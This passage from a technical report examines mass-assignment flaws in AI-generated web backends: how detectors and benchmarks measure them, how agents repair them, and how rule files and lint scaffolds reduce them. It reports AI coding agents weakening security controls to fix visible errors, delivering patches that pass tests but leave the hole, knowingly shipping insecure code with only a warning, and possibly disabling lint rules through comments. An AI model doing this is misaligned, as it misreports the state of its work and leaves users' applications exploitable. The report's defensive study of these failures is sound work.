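These results are much less informative about mass assignment than about access control in general. Duarte and colleagues list each advisory under the first weakness class assigned to it. Fifteen are CWE-639, where a user reaches someone else's record through its identifier, and ten are CWE-862, missing authorization. The other five have broader access-control labels. None of the advisories is listed under CWE-915, the class that covers mass assignment.

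The labels undercount the defect, however. One of the 30 is the Flowise document-store flaw, which OSV titles "Mass Assignment in DocumentStore Create Endpoint". ABSENTIA lists it as CWE-284, improper access control, and Snyk's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key Affecting flowise package* (2026) files it under CWE-639. Finding out how many of the others are mass assignment would mean reading their advisories. Anyone who searches an advisory database for CWE-915 alone will also undercount the defect.

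Duarte and colleagues don't report whether ABSENTIA found the Flowise flaw, so its success rate on mass assignment is unknown. CodeQL and Semgrep found nothing, so they evidently missed the flaw, but one miss is weak evidence against using static rules for this defect. The 30 advisories cover only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so CodeQL's Ruby query had nothing to examine. Duarte and colleagues explain the tools' lack of findings by arguing that no general rule can describe who owns what. That explains why a tool would miss an absent ownership check better than why it would miss `Object.assign(record, body)`.

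### Detectors that only send requests

Black-box detectors work from an API description, usually in the OpenAPI format, and don't need source code. The description lists the fields that each operation accepts and returns. If the API returns a field that no operation accepts, the field is probably meant to be read-only, and a detector can try to write it.

Corradini and colleagues automated this in 2023. Their tool infers what each operation does from its HTTP method, so `POST` creates a record and `PUT` or `PATCH` updates one. It then has to work out which operations concern the same kind of record. It reduces field names to their stems, so that singular and plural forms match, and describes each operation by which names it uses. A clustering algorithm groups operations with similar sets of names. Within a group $G$, the read-only fields are

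$$\Big(\bigcup_{o \in \text{reads}(G)} \text{out}(o)\Big) \setminus \Big(\bigcup_{o \in \text{writes}(G)} \text{in}(o)\Big),$$

where $\text{out}(o)$ contains the fields that operation $o$ returns and $\text{in}(o)$ those that it accepts. In VAmPI, the library application, listing users returns `admin` but registration doesn't accept it, which leaves `admin` as the field to attack.

To test an update for the vulnerability, the tool creates a record, reads it, sends an update with the extra field, and reads the record again. It can then delete the record. A second sequence puts the field in the creation request. The tool reports a vulnerability only if the field takes the submitted value, so it does not flag a server that returns 200 but ignores the field.

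According to Corradini and colleagues, the tool found all the vulnerabilities in almost all of their case studies, with no false positives. But they had seeded those flaws, and finding seeded flaws is easier than finding unknown ones. Mazidi and colleagues' 2024 search of public API descriptions confirmed flaws in six of 25 suspect APIs, which gives a better idea of the yield in practice.

The inference has three weaknesses that matter for generated applications. First, some frameworks write the API description from the code. If a FastAPI handler uses a SQLModel table class as its request type, users can set `role`, and the generated description lists it as an accepted field. The detector therefore classifies `role` as a field users may write and never tests it. A handwritten description, as in many Express projects, avoids this problem if it lists only the form's fields.

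An administrator's page would also make the detector skip `role`, the column that matters most. In the matrix for the `users` table, an administrator's edit accepts `role`, so the formula removes it from the read-only fields of the whole group. The detector would still try `credits` and `is_verified`. Corradini and colleagues let developers label each operation's record type by hand, and giving the administrator's routes their own type should put `role` back among the read-only fields.

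The third weakness is that the tool can't detect columns that no response contains. If an application leaves `org_id` out of its responses, which is otherwise good practice, the tool misses that column.

More recent work combines fuzzing, in which a tool generates large numbers of requests, with checks for access-policy violations. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri's 2026 fuzzer looks for contradictions in an API's responses, such as a user who gets a 403 for a record but can still change it by another method. Ana's attack produces no such contradiction. She is allowed to update her own profile, so a success response is correct for an ordinary edit and doesn't show whether the attack worked. To find mass assignment, the fuzzer would have to add undeclared fields and read the record back, as the 2023 tool did. A team with the source code can instead loop over the real column list, which is simpler and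 avoids all three weaknesses.

### How often models repair access control correctly

Once a test has confirmed a flaw, a coding agent can usually write the repair. Liu and colleagues measured this in 2026 with 46 published access-control flaws in six web applications. Their benchmark is called BAC-Bench, as is ABSENTIA's, but the two have no applications in common. Each flaw came with one program that carried out the attack and another that checked legitimate use. For unauthorized writes, the attack program inspected the database instead of relying on the server's reply. A repair counted only if it stopped the attack and kept legitimate use working.

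| System | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Eight models, one reply each | 37.7% |
| The same models, with error messages when a patch would not apply | 51.2% |
| The same models, also able to request files from the repository | 66.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 76.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.0% |

The first row reflects clerical errors as well as poor judgement. The patch tool rejected more than a third of those patches because they had wrong line counts, paths or surrounding text. Access to the repository helped with the substance of the fixes. Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, tried to fix a flaw in the wiki software XWiki by checking whether an account's `disabled` property was set. XWiki uses a property called `active` instead, which the model could have learned from a file it had not received. An agent repairing a profile handler likewise needs the data model, the administrator's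 routes and the page that sends the request.

Liu and colleagues describe their benchmark as covering missing function-level checks and access to other people's objects. They give no separate results for property-level flaws, the category that includes mass assignment. Agents may do better on mass assignment, because replacing `req.body` with two named fields looks easier than reconstructing an ownership rule across several files, but the benchmark results don't show whether they do.

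Its definition of success would also be too lenient for this defect. The definition requires a patch to block the requests $Q_d$ that exploit the reported flaw $d$, which may be only some of the requests that violate the policy. Suppose a report says that users can set `role`, and a model adds this line:

```js
delete req.body.role;
await user.update(req.body);
```

The patch would count as effective because it blocks every request in $Q_d$ that sets `role` and leaves ordinary edits alone, but Ana can still send `org_id` or `credits`. A report to an agent should therefore include the cause (the request determines which columns are written) and a list of the columns that the route may write.

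### Repairs that pass the tests and leave the hole

Liu and colleagues examined 2,735 model-written patches that applied and compiled. Of these, 810 failed the functional test, the security test or both. In 588 of the failures (about 73%), the application worked properly but the attack still succeeded. A project that ran only its functional tests would have accepted all 588, more than a fifth of the patches examined.

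The paper sorts the faults into four kinds, and a patch may have several. The percentages are shares of the 2,735 patches, and the last column gives an equivalent for the profile handler.

| Fault | Share of patches | Equivalent in a mass assignment repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy | 23.4% | The new allow-list includes `role` because the model copied the table's columns |
| Unreliable mechanism | 18.2% | The code deletes `isAdmin`, but the column is `is_admin` |
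| Incomplete coverage | 10.6% | `PATCH` has an allow-list, but `PUT` or the bulk route does not |
| Wrong position | 6.0% | A new validation function exists, but the handler never calls it |

A patch that puts the right check in the wrong place can look convincing in review. For the note-taking application Memos, DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote a sensible ownership check in a `Validate` method, but the vulnerable route never called that method. The equivalent mistake in a mass assignment fix is a handler that runs `schema.parse(req.body)` and then saves `req.body` instead of the parsed result. A reviewer should trace the value that reaches the database call, even if the patch adds the right code above it.

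People also leave gaps when they repair code. In 2023, the developers of Apache InLong, a data-integration framework, added the missing permission checks for deleting, stopping and restarting data sources. A related operation, `forceDelete`, had the same flaw, which remained unfixed for more than three years. Several models protected it without being asked while repairing the original three operations. Liu and colleagues reported the flaw, and the maintainers released a fix in June 2026. Flowise's developers left a similar gap when they repaired document stores before chatflows. Repeating the original text search after each repair, and explaining every remaining match, can help reveal such gaps.

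A repair can also be too strict. In March 2023, OpenEMR, a medical records system, added a permission check for prescriptions but looked up the permission as `prescriptions`, when its configured value was `rx`. The check stopped the attack but also blocked physicians from writing prescriptions until a user complained in May. For a profile handler, the likely equivalent is an allow-list that omits a field an older page still sends. Searching the front end for every form that calls the route reveals most of these omissions before release.

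The retest should repeat the request that confirmed the flaw, try every privileged column on every route, and make an ordinary edit as each kind of caller.

None of this undoes changes that users made before the repair. If the profile handler was live, some accounts may already have roles that nobody granted:

```sql
SELECT id, email, created_at FROM users WHERE role = 'admin' ORDER BY created_at;
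```

Someone who knows the organisation should check that list and the equivalent ones for credits, plans and workspace membership. If the application copies roles into login tokens, the team should revoke the old tokens as well.

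## Measuring how often models write unfiltered binding

To estimate how often a model writes unfiltered binding, researchers have to generate many handlers, try to set a privileged column through each, and count the successes. The most direct evidence is a master's thesis that reports three cases found by hand. Larger studies cover more applications, but they count wider categories of vulnerability or use scanners that have no rule for mass assignment.

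### Three cases in a Turku thesis

In *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) asked GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to build five kinds of backend: user login, role-based access control, file uploads, payments and webhooks. Each model attempted each task five times, producing 75 backends, all in FastAPI with PostgreSQL. Khan left the system prompt empty and gave no security advice, to measure what a developer who doesn't think about security would get.

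The prompt for the access-control task described a document management system with three roles: Admin, Editor and Viewer. It specified which role could delete, update or read documents and required endpoints for those actions. It didn't cover registration or how a user gets a role. The models consistently added user management anyway, and the defect appeared in that code.

In two of GPT-5.2's backends and one of DeepSeek's, a person creating an account could include `"role": "admin"` and become an administrator. GPT-5.2 had listed `role` directly in `UserCreate`, the class that defines the request. DeepSeek's version of the class inherited it:

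```python
class UserBase(BaseModel):
    username: str
    email: EmailStr
    role: UserRole

class UserCreate(UserBase):      # inherits role
    password: str
```

DeepSeek's handler then created the record with `role=user.role`. (A diagram in the thesis shows the whole request going into the record, but the printed code copies the fields by name.) Both models wrote an input schema without being asked, as FastAPI encourages, and both included a privileged field in it. This is a little evidence that models write allow-lists unprompted, and that those lists can still be wrong.

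| Model | Access-control backends generated | Audited by hand | Mass assignment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 3 |

For each task, Khan audited only the three backends with the fewest automated findings and the three with the most, so three cases out of six can't be treated as an overall rate. Khan presents the results as examples of what can go wrong. If all three cases are genuine, unfiltered binding affects at least 20% of the 15 access-control backends, or 4% of all 75. The true figure could be higher, because the planned attacks for this task involved changing document identifiers and forging login tokens, neither of which reveals a writable role. We can learn almost nothing about Gemini from its single backend. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

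The thesis is inconsistent about who could create accounts, which affects whether the cases are genuine. Its chapter on automated scanning describes all three models as restricting account creation to administrators, with no public registration. If so, accepting `role` would be correct, since administrators may choose a new user's role. But the chapter's later account of manual testing describes a registration endpoint that made anyone an administrator. DeepSeek's printed handler supports the later account, because its signature takes a database connection but not a logged-in user. Readers can settle the question for GPT-5.2 by checking the generated code, which Khan has published.

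The automated tools flagged none of the three. Two static scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, raised alerts on 61 of the 75 backends, and about three-quarters of their verified findings in the access-control task were hard-coded credentials. Schemathesis, a fuzzer that generates requests from an API's description, produced 161 findings across all the tasks. But `role` was part of the declared request, so a request that set it passed validation. Schemathesis also failed to log in to the access-control backends, so it could test only their public endpoints.

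GPT-5.2's two vulnerable backends had no static findings and were in the group with the fewest automated findings for their task. Anyone who used the scanners to choose the safest version would probably have chosen one of them. Khan found flaws by hand in 22 of the 30 audited backends, including a payment check that concurrent requests could bypass and a webhook handler that sent requests to any address a caller supplied.

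### Counts of wider categories

The audit of 200 deployed applications by Deng and colleagues, discussed earlier for its findings on tenant identifiers, has a sample better suited to estimating rates. The researchers began with 9,041 open-source applications in which an agent had written the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the code. Of these, 984 were live web applications, and the researchers chose 200 of those at random.

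Two coding agents, each using two sets of security instructions, produced 11,150 reports on the 200 applications. The researchers removed duplicates and tested whether each flaw was exploitable, which left 1,287 candidates. Two researchers reviewed every candidate and accepted 1,186. In total, 182 applications (91%) had at least one vulnerability.

The audit doesn't count mass assignment separately. It sorts vulnerabilities by the categories of OWASP's list for web applications, and mass assignment could belong to either of two. A reviewer would put Ana's promotion under broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications, if classifying by effect, or under data integrity failures, which affected only 6%, if following MITRE's mapping of CWE-915. Neither percentage measures how often mass assignment occurs.

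The audit's findings on causes are more useful here. The most common cause, unstated security requirements, accounts for 55.5% of the vulnerabilities. But the researchers worked out the causes from the code, its comments and its commit history, so a requirement that a user typed into the chat and the agent ignored could look the same as one that nobody typed. Deng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for insecure instructions from users. They could identify these only where the repository preserved a trace, and they found nine cases.

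Another 100 vulnerabilities arose when an agent fixed a visible error by weakening a security control. In a profile handler, the equivalent would be a phone number that doesn't save and an agent that replaces the list of fields with the whole request body. A study that asks for a handler once and tests the first answer would miss this. (The audit's authors also ran a replay experiment on what lowers the number of flaws.)

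Counts from static scanners, by contrast, can be too low. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) lists the most common scanner findings for features of generated applications. For updating a database record, they are SQL injection in JavaScript and exposed stack traces in Python. For registering an account, they are Flask's debug mode and missing rate limits. Mass assignment appears under neither feature, but that is no evidence that the code was safe. The rule names have the format of CodeQL, whose mass assignment query covers Ruby on Rails, not JavaScript or Python.

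### What BaxBench attacks

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests generated backends by attacking them. It describes 28 small applications, such as a shopping cart and a service for creating user accounts. A model must build each one in 14 frameworks, making 392 tasks. Functional tests check whether the program works, and exploits written by security experts then attack it through its API or inspect the files and database it leaves behind.

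The benchmark reports two scores. If $N$ is the number of generated programs, $W$ the number that pass every functional test, and $S$ the number that also resist every exploit, then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{W}{N}, \qquad \text{sec\_pass@1} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

The share of working programs that an exploit can break is therefore $1 - S/W$. In early 2025 this was about half for the models tested, and the best model's sec_pass@1 was 35%. Those scores are now mostly out of date, but the method is still useful. A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands it may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

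The published table of 13 weaknesses omits CWE-915 but includes improper access control (CWE-284), which the account-creation scenario tests, and incorrect authorization (CWE-863). An exploit that submits an extra `role` could be classified under either, so checking whether there is one requires reading the exploit code. Even if one exists, the main scores don't measure the rate of mass assignment, because a program counts as insecure if any of its exploits succeeds.

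Adding such an exploit would not be enough, because in BaxBench the model designs its own tables, and many programs may have no `role` column to attack. The prompt also includes an OpenAPI description that lists the fields of each request, which is close to a ready-made allow-list. With three models, this description raised the share of working programs by 5.8 to 9.6 percentage points over a plain-text version, and the share that were both working and secure by 1.9 to 3.9 points. The rate of unfiltered binding measured with such exact descriptions could therefore be lower than the rate for someone who types a single sentence.

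In *AutoBaxBuilder*, the pipeline in which models write security tests, a model adds the weakness to an implementation considered secure, or repairs a vulnerable one. A test for mass assignment should copy this step. Another prompt has the model refine or discard an exploit that failed or succeeded for the wrong reason. The prompts have a placeholder for the weakness, so a researcher could enter CWE-915.

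### A protocol for this one defect

A sound measurement starts from an existing application, so that every sample has the same column to attack.

1. Supply a small working project with a login system and Ana's `users` table, in which `role` defaults to `member`. Include an administrator's page that checks the column.
2. Ask for a profile editor in a prompt that doesn't mention security or privileged columns.
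3. Generate many samples, each in a fresh copy of the project and a new session.
4. Check that an ordinary edit changes the stored name.
5. Send another ordinary edit with `"role": "admin"` added, then read the stored role.
6. Read the code of every exploitable handler and record how `role` reached the database.

The wording of the prompt matters because it can give the model the correct allow-list. "Let users edit their name and email address" does this, while "let users edit their profile" leaves the model to choose the fields. Both are realistic requests, and a study that uses both should report them separately. It should also save everything else the model received, including rule files and the coding agent's system prompt, since either may contain security advice. Khan used an empty system prompt, which isolates the model's own behavior, but most people use a coding agent that supplies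 one.

Repeated samples need some randomness, which the temperature setting controls. Khan used a temperature of 0.7 because values near zero would have made the five attempts almost identical. Vero and colleagues took ten samples per task at 0.4 from models without extended reasoning, but only one per task from reasoning models, to save time and money. One sample per task is enough to estimate an average across many tasks, but not to measure how consistently a model handles any one of them.

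The test environment can cause failures unrelated to the model's judgement. In Khan's pilot runs, a limit of 4,000 tokens cut off DeepSeek's payment code mid-function every time, so the main experiment allowed every model 8,000. Backends with asynchronous database drivers crashed on start-up because they received a connection address in the wrong format. Before counting anything, a researcher should check the procedure on one handler known to be vulnerable and one known to be safe.

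The attack also has to reach the right route. A model may put the profile editor at a different address from the one requested, or add a second endpoint that changes users. DeepSeek's vulnerable registration handler was not among the actions Khan's prompt requested, so a test of only those actions would have missed it. Listing the application's routes after generation helps find such extra endpoints, which the study should record separately from the requested editor.

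Step 6 is necessary because unfiltered binding and exploitability are different properties:

| How the handler writes fields | Users can set `role` | Users cannot set `role` |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole request body | Ana's original profile handler | The same handler on a table with no `role` column |
| Copies a list of named fields | DeepSeek's registration handler | An allow-list of `name` and `email` |

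A search for `req.body` in the generated code measures the top row, and the attack measures the left-hand column. A paper that reports only one number should make clear which it measured. The attack result matters more to a user who wants to know whether the application is safe today, while the code pattern is more useful for predicting what will happen when a column is added to the database table.

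### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher generates 60 profile handlers with one model. An ordinary edit works in 48 of them, and the extra field makes Ana an administrator in 18 of those 48. The estimated rate among working handlers is

$$\hat p = \frac{18}{48} = 37.5\%.$$

With so few handlers, the model's true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions in small samples, gives a range of plausible values. For $n$ working handlers and 95% confidence, with $z = 1.96$, it is

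$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.375$ and $n = 48$, the interval is 0.384 ± 0.132, or roughly 25% to 52%. The researcher can say that the defect is common in this setting, but not whether it affects a quarter of working handlers or half. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many handlers.

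If two models had true defect rates of 37.5% and 20%, a study would need about 100 working handlers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five attempts per model, as in each of Khan's tasks, can reveal a defect but are too few to rank the models.

A result of zero needs an interval too. If none of the 48 handlers had been exploitable, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, according to the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of samples to get an approximate upper limit. Deng and colleagues used the same rule to put their method's miss rate below 15%, after an independent audit of 20 repositories found no vulnerability that the method had missed.

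These calculations assume that the samples are independent. Suppose the 60 handlers came from 12 differently worded prompts, with five samples each. If one wording leads the model to copy the whole body, it will probably do so in several of its five samples, and the later ones add little information. Statisticians allow for this by using a smaller effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

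Here $m$ is the average number of working handlers per prompt, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results for a single prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different prompts) to 1 (identical). With four working handlers per prompt and $\rho = 0.5$, the 48 handlers give as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 20% to 59%. Using a single prompt for all 60 avoids this calculation, but the result applies only to that wording.

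### The denominator

Several headline figures can be calculated from the same invented experiment. For one of them, suppose that four of the 12 handlers that failed the ordinary edit would also let Ana set her role.

| What the figure describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working handlers that are exploitable | 18 of 48 | 37.5% |
| Generated handlers that work and are exploitable | 18 of 60 | 30.0% |
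| Generated handlers that are exploitable, working or not | 22 of 60 | 36.7% |
| Generated handlers that work and resist the attack | 30 of 60 | 50.0% |

For this defect, the share among working handlers is usually the best choice, because people tend to discard or repair a page that doesn't save. Dividing by all generated handlers makes a model look safer when more of its handlers fail. Suppose a second model produces only 24 working handlers out of 60, and 12 of those 24 are exploitable. Exploitable handlers make up 20% of its total, compared with 30% for the first model, but 50% of its working handlers, compared with 37.5% for the first model.

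Real results can reverse in the same way. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports several runs of BaxBench's 28 scenarios, including these two:

| Run | Working | Working and secure | Share of all 28 | Share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call to a model, FastAPI, no security reminder | 26 | 17 | 61% | 65% |
| Agent given security requirements, Flask | 19 | 16 | 57% | 84% |

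The FastAPI run is slightly ahead when measured across all scenarios, but well behind when measured across working programs only. The runs differ in framework and set-up as well as security guidance, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the guidance. The paper treats the share among working programs as descriptive because the groups of working programs differ. Vero and colleagues had the same difficulty when they gave models detailed security instructions. The models then produced more programs that were both working and secure, but generally fewer working programs overall.

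The measured rate also depends on how a study counts programs it couldn't fully test. In the Flask run, the security tests didn't all finish for ten of the 28 programs. The reported 17% insecure rate covers only the other 18, of which about three were insecure. The rate for all 28 would be 11% if the remaining ten were all secure and 46% if they were all insecure. A study of mass assignment should report how many handlers it couldn't assess rather than count them as safe.

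Repairing broken output also affects the denominator. Three of Gemini's backends wouldn't start because of misplaced function parameters. Khan reordered the parameters before scanning the programs, so they stayed in the sample. Under the protocol above, a handler that needs such a repair would count as not working. Either rule is reasonable if the researcher chooses it before seeing which handlers are vulnerable.

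### The framework

An average across frameworks may be far from the rate for any one of them. Suppose the 48 working handlers were split evenly between Express and Rails, and the attack succeeded on 16 of the 24 Express handlers (67%) but only two of the 24 Rails handlers (8%). The combined rate would still be 37.5%. If the researcher had chosen three Express handlers for every Rails handler, the same two rates would have produced a combined rate of 52%. A study should therefore report each framework separately and explain any weighting.

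This split is invented, but a gap in that direction is plausible because Rails rejects an unfiltered request and Express does not. Results for security in general may not follow the same order, because Vero and colleagues found that models wrote less secure code in frameworks for less popular languages, and Ruby is less popular than JavaScript. They also found that secure programs in Express and Gin were around 10% longer than exploitable ones, compared with an average of 5.9% across the benchmark. That comparison covers many weaknesses, but it is consistent with the idea that the shortest code in those two frameworks is often unsafe.

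All of Khan's cases come from FastAPI, so the thesis can't show how often the same models would copy a whole request body in Express, which makes that easy.

### Who introduced the role column

The protocol supplies the `role` column, which resembles adding a feature to an established application. The model may infer from the column that members shouldn't set it. Khan's prompt specified three roles and left the model to design the table and the way people receive a role. That is a harder test in one respect, because a new user has to get a role from somewhere, and a field in the registration request is the shortest solution. Khan's prompt also didn't rule out letting people register as Viewers or Editors, so a fair attack has to submit `admin`, a role that no reasonable reading of the prompt would let people choose for themselves.

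A third arrangement is to ask for a complete application without mentioning roles. Many samples will then have no privileged column, so the attack can't succeed on them even if the handler copies every field. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 48 applications work, 16 of them have a `role` column, and Ana can set it in six. The rate is 12.5% among all working applications but 37.5% among the 16 with a `role` column. The lower rate estimates the share of new applications that are vulnerable on their first day, while the higher one is closer to the risk for a team whose application already has roles.

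A study can add a second stage to catch handlers that become vulnerable only when the table gains a privileged column. The researcher first asks the model for a profile editor for a table with only `id`, `name` and `email`, then asks for an administrator's page that assigns roles, and finally sends Ana's request to the profile editor.

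## Prompts, rule files and scaffolds that reduce unsafe binding

A team can put rules for how a coding agent writes request data to the database in three places: the prompt for the feature, a project file that the agent reads every session, or the code itself, as a check that makes unsafe code fail. A rule in the prompt takes seconds to write but covers only that feature. Setting up a check takes an afternoon, but it works even when nobody remembers the rule.

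Four recent studies test whether security instructions lead models to write safer code. They show which kinds of instruction tend to help, but none gives a separate result for mass assignment, so we can't tell from their percentages how often a prompt would protect Ana's `role` column.

### The request

The simplest measure is to finish the sentence that the user typed:

```text
Let users edit their profile. They may change only their name and avatar.
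Ignore every other field in the request. Add a test that sends an extra
"role": "admin" and checks that the stored role has not changed.
```

The second sentence gives the agent the allow-list it would otherwise have to guess. The last gives it a test that fails if the handler accepts fields the user shouldn't be able to set.

This depends on the user knowing which columns need protection. A user who doesn't know can first ask the agent to list every column in the table and say which ones ordinary users should be able to change. The answer is a draft of the matrix of columns and operations, which a person can correct before the agent writes any code. Unless the project saves that matrix, this work has to be repeated for the next feature request.

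### A project file

Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called `CLAUDE.md`, and many other agents read `AGENTS.md`. For an application with the earlier `users` table, the file could contain this:

```md
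## Writing request data to the database

These rules apply to every route, server action and background job that
creates or updates a row.

1. Never pass a request body to the ORM, whether directly, by spreading it
   or through `Object.assign`. Parse it with the input schema for that
   operation, then name each column in the write.
2. `docs/write-matrix.md` lists who may set each column in each operation.
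   A schema may contain only what the matrix allows its caller to send. If
   a column is missing from the matrix, leave it out and ask.
3. Never generate an input schema from a table, and never share one between
   users and administrators.
4. Ordinary users may never set `id`, `role`, `is_verified`, `credits`,
   `org_id` or `created_at`, at sign-up or later.
5. If a form field does not save, do not fix it by accepting the whole body.
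6. Every new write route needs a test that sends each forbidden column and
   then reads the stored row.
7. If a request conflicts with these rules, stop and ask. Do not write the
   code and add a warning.
```

A rule such as "validate all input" would be much weaker, because an agent can obey it by checking that `admin` is a valid role. Rule 1 specifies a code pattern that a reviewer can search for. Rule 4 is a deny-list and will go out of date when someone adds a `plan` column, so it only backs up the matrix in rule 2.

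*Agent Skills* (Cano Gabarda, 2026) describes skills, a related format, as folders and files that adapt an agent to particular tasks. Anthropic released the format in October 2025, and other agents have since adopted it. An agent always has the project file in its context, but it normally loads a skill's full text only when the task seems to match the skill's description.

### The code

A scaffold is code that is in place before the agent starts and limits what it can easily write. For Express, it can be a small wrapper that reads the request body, parses it, and gives the rest of the handler only the result:

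```ts
// src/http/write-route.ts: the only file that may read req.body
import type { RequestHandler } from "express";
import { z } from "zod";

export function writeRoute<T>(
  schema: z.ZodType<T>,
  run: (input: T, userId: string) => Promise<unknown>,
): RequestHandler {
  return async (req, res) => {
    const parsed = schema.safeParse(req.body);
    if (!parsed.success) {
      res.status(400).json({ error: "Invalid input" });
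      return;
    }
    res.json(await run(parsed.data, req.user.id));
  };
}
```

The profile handler then looks like this, with the `SelfEdit` schema from the matrix:

```ts
app.patch("/api/profile", requireLogin, writeRoute(SelfEdit, (input, userId) =>
  prisma.user.update({
    where: { id: userId },
    data: { name: input.name, avatar_url: input.avatar_url },
    select: { name: true, avatar_url: true },
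  }),
));
```

The inner function never receives `req`, so it has no raw body to pass on. If Ana adds `role` to her request, Zod drops that field before the function runs.

An agent could still ignore the wrapper and write an ordinary handler. ESLint, the standard linter for JavaScript, can reject that:

```js
// eslint.config.js, added to the existing configuration
const data =
  "CallExpression[callee.property.name=/^(create|update)$/]" +
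  " > ObjectExpression > Property[key.name='data']";

export default [
  {
    files: ["src/**/*.ts"],
    ignores: ["src/http/write-route.ts"],
    linterOptions: { noInlineConfig: true },
    rules: {
      "no-restricted-syntax": ["error",
        { selector: "MemberExpression[property.name='body'][object.name=/^req(uest)?$/]",
          message: "Use writeRoute() with an input schema." },
        { selector: "ObjectPattern > Property[key.name='body']",
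          message: "Use writeRoute() with an input schema." },
        { selector: `${data}[value.type!='ObjectExpression']`,
          message: "Name each column in data." },
        { selector: `${data} > ObjectExpression > SpreadElement`,
          message: "Name each column in data." },
      ],
    },
  },
];
```

The first two patterns catch `req.body` and `const { body } = req`. The other two catch Prisma writes that take their columns from a variable or a spread. The `noInlineConfig` option makes ESLint ignore comments that switch a rule off, which an agent might otherwise add to get past the error. The error messages also matter, because an agent will probably do what they suggest.

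The linter has to run where it can block a merge, and a person should approve any change to its configuration, the wrapper or the input schemas. Rails has had a similar safeguard since it began rejecting unfiltered parameters. None of the four studies measures how much a wrapper or lint rule reduces mass assignment. The argument for using them is that a check that rejects `req.body` works the same way regardless of the agent's training or context.

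### A replay of 70 past flaws

The most useful experiment on prompts comes from Deng and colleagues, who audited deployed applications and then tested whether agents would repeat the same mistakes. They randomly chose 70 of the vulnerabilities they could reconstruct, covering seven of the eight causes they had identified. They left out the eighth, invented library functions, because it is hard to reproduce. For each vulnerability, they restored the project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same functionality, and judged by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

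The baseline was a short, non-expert prompt to GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle model of its family, in an agent with default settings. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. The experiment made three attempts at each of 70 flaws in each of the eight configurations, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The table shows how often the flaw returned. The third column covers flaws that arose because the request left out a security requirement, and the last covers flaws an agent introduced by weakening a control to fix a visible error.

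| Configuration | All flaws (210 runs) | Unstated requirement (66 runs) | Fix that weakened a control (27 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% | 24.2% | 48.1% |
| Prompt adds "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| Agent has a security skill | 11.9% | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% | 33.3% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% | 40.7% |
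| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% | 24.2% | 37.0% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.7% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% | 36.4% | 55.6% |

The phrase "ready for production" and the security skill each cut the rate by more than half. They differ by only two runs, which is too few to rank them. Their lead over the baseline is less certain than it would be with 210 independent runs, because the runs are three attempts at each of 70 flaws. If all three attempts at a flaw always agreed, the sample would effectively be 70, and the production prompt's 14.8-point improvement would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than measured.

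The third column is the closest to Ana's handler, because "let users edit their profile" doesn't mention the role. If a model has already learned that users shouldn't set their own role, adding "ready for production" may be enough to make it apply that rule. But the phrase doesn't specify whether `plan` or `status` is privileged in the application.

The detailed technical prompt did worst, with a rate 20 points above the baseline. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' traces that detailed instructions made agents follow the specification more literally and use less of their own judgement. A profile-page equivalent might be "accept a JSON object of user fields and update the record with Sequelize", and the vulnerable handler fits that description. Every prompt in the experiment withheld the security requirement, so the 45.7% applies to technical detail that leaves it out and is no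 reason to avoid naming the permitted fields.

A stronger model helped only up to a point. The rate fell from 39.5% with Luna to 25.7% with Terra, but Sol's rate was 26.2%, a difference of one run from Terra's. Terra and Sol had identical rates on unstated requirements. These results cover only one model family, so they don't establish a general limit, but they give teams little reason to expect a more expensive model to replace the rule.

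In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a comment, warning or recommendation instead of a fix. In the profile handler, this might be a note above `user.update(req.body)` saying that the fields need restricting before launch. Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk block completion, and both rule 7 and the lint rule follow that advice. The researchers found no such admission in the other 344 runs, so an agent usually needs to learn about the risk as well as act on it.

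Three identical attempts also gave inconsistent results in 22% of the pairings of a flaw with a configuration. A team that adds a rule file and gets one safe handler has therefore learned little about whether the file works.

An agent had already introduced each of the 70 flaws once, so 25.7% measures how often known mistakes recur, not how often agents make them in ordinary tasks. Deng and colleagues also don't report whether the requested features worked, and a profile page that saved nothing would count as a success because it wouldn't contain the flaw.

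### Why SusVibes found prompting inadequate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with SusVibes, a benchmark they first released in December 2025. The current version has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python repositories. Each task uses a feature that a human programmer once wrote insecurely and later fixed. An agent gets the repository without the feature's code and must write it again from a description that doesn't mention security. Tests from the original project, revised where they depended too closely on the original fix, check whether the new code works and whether it avoids the old vulnerability.

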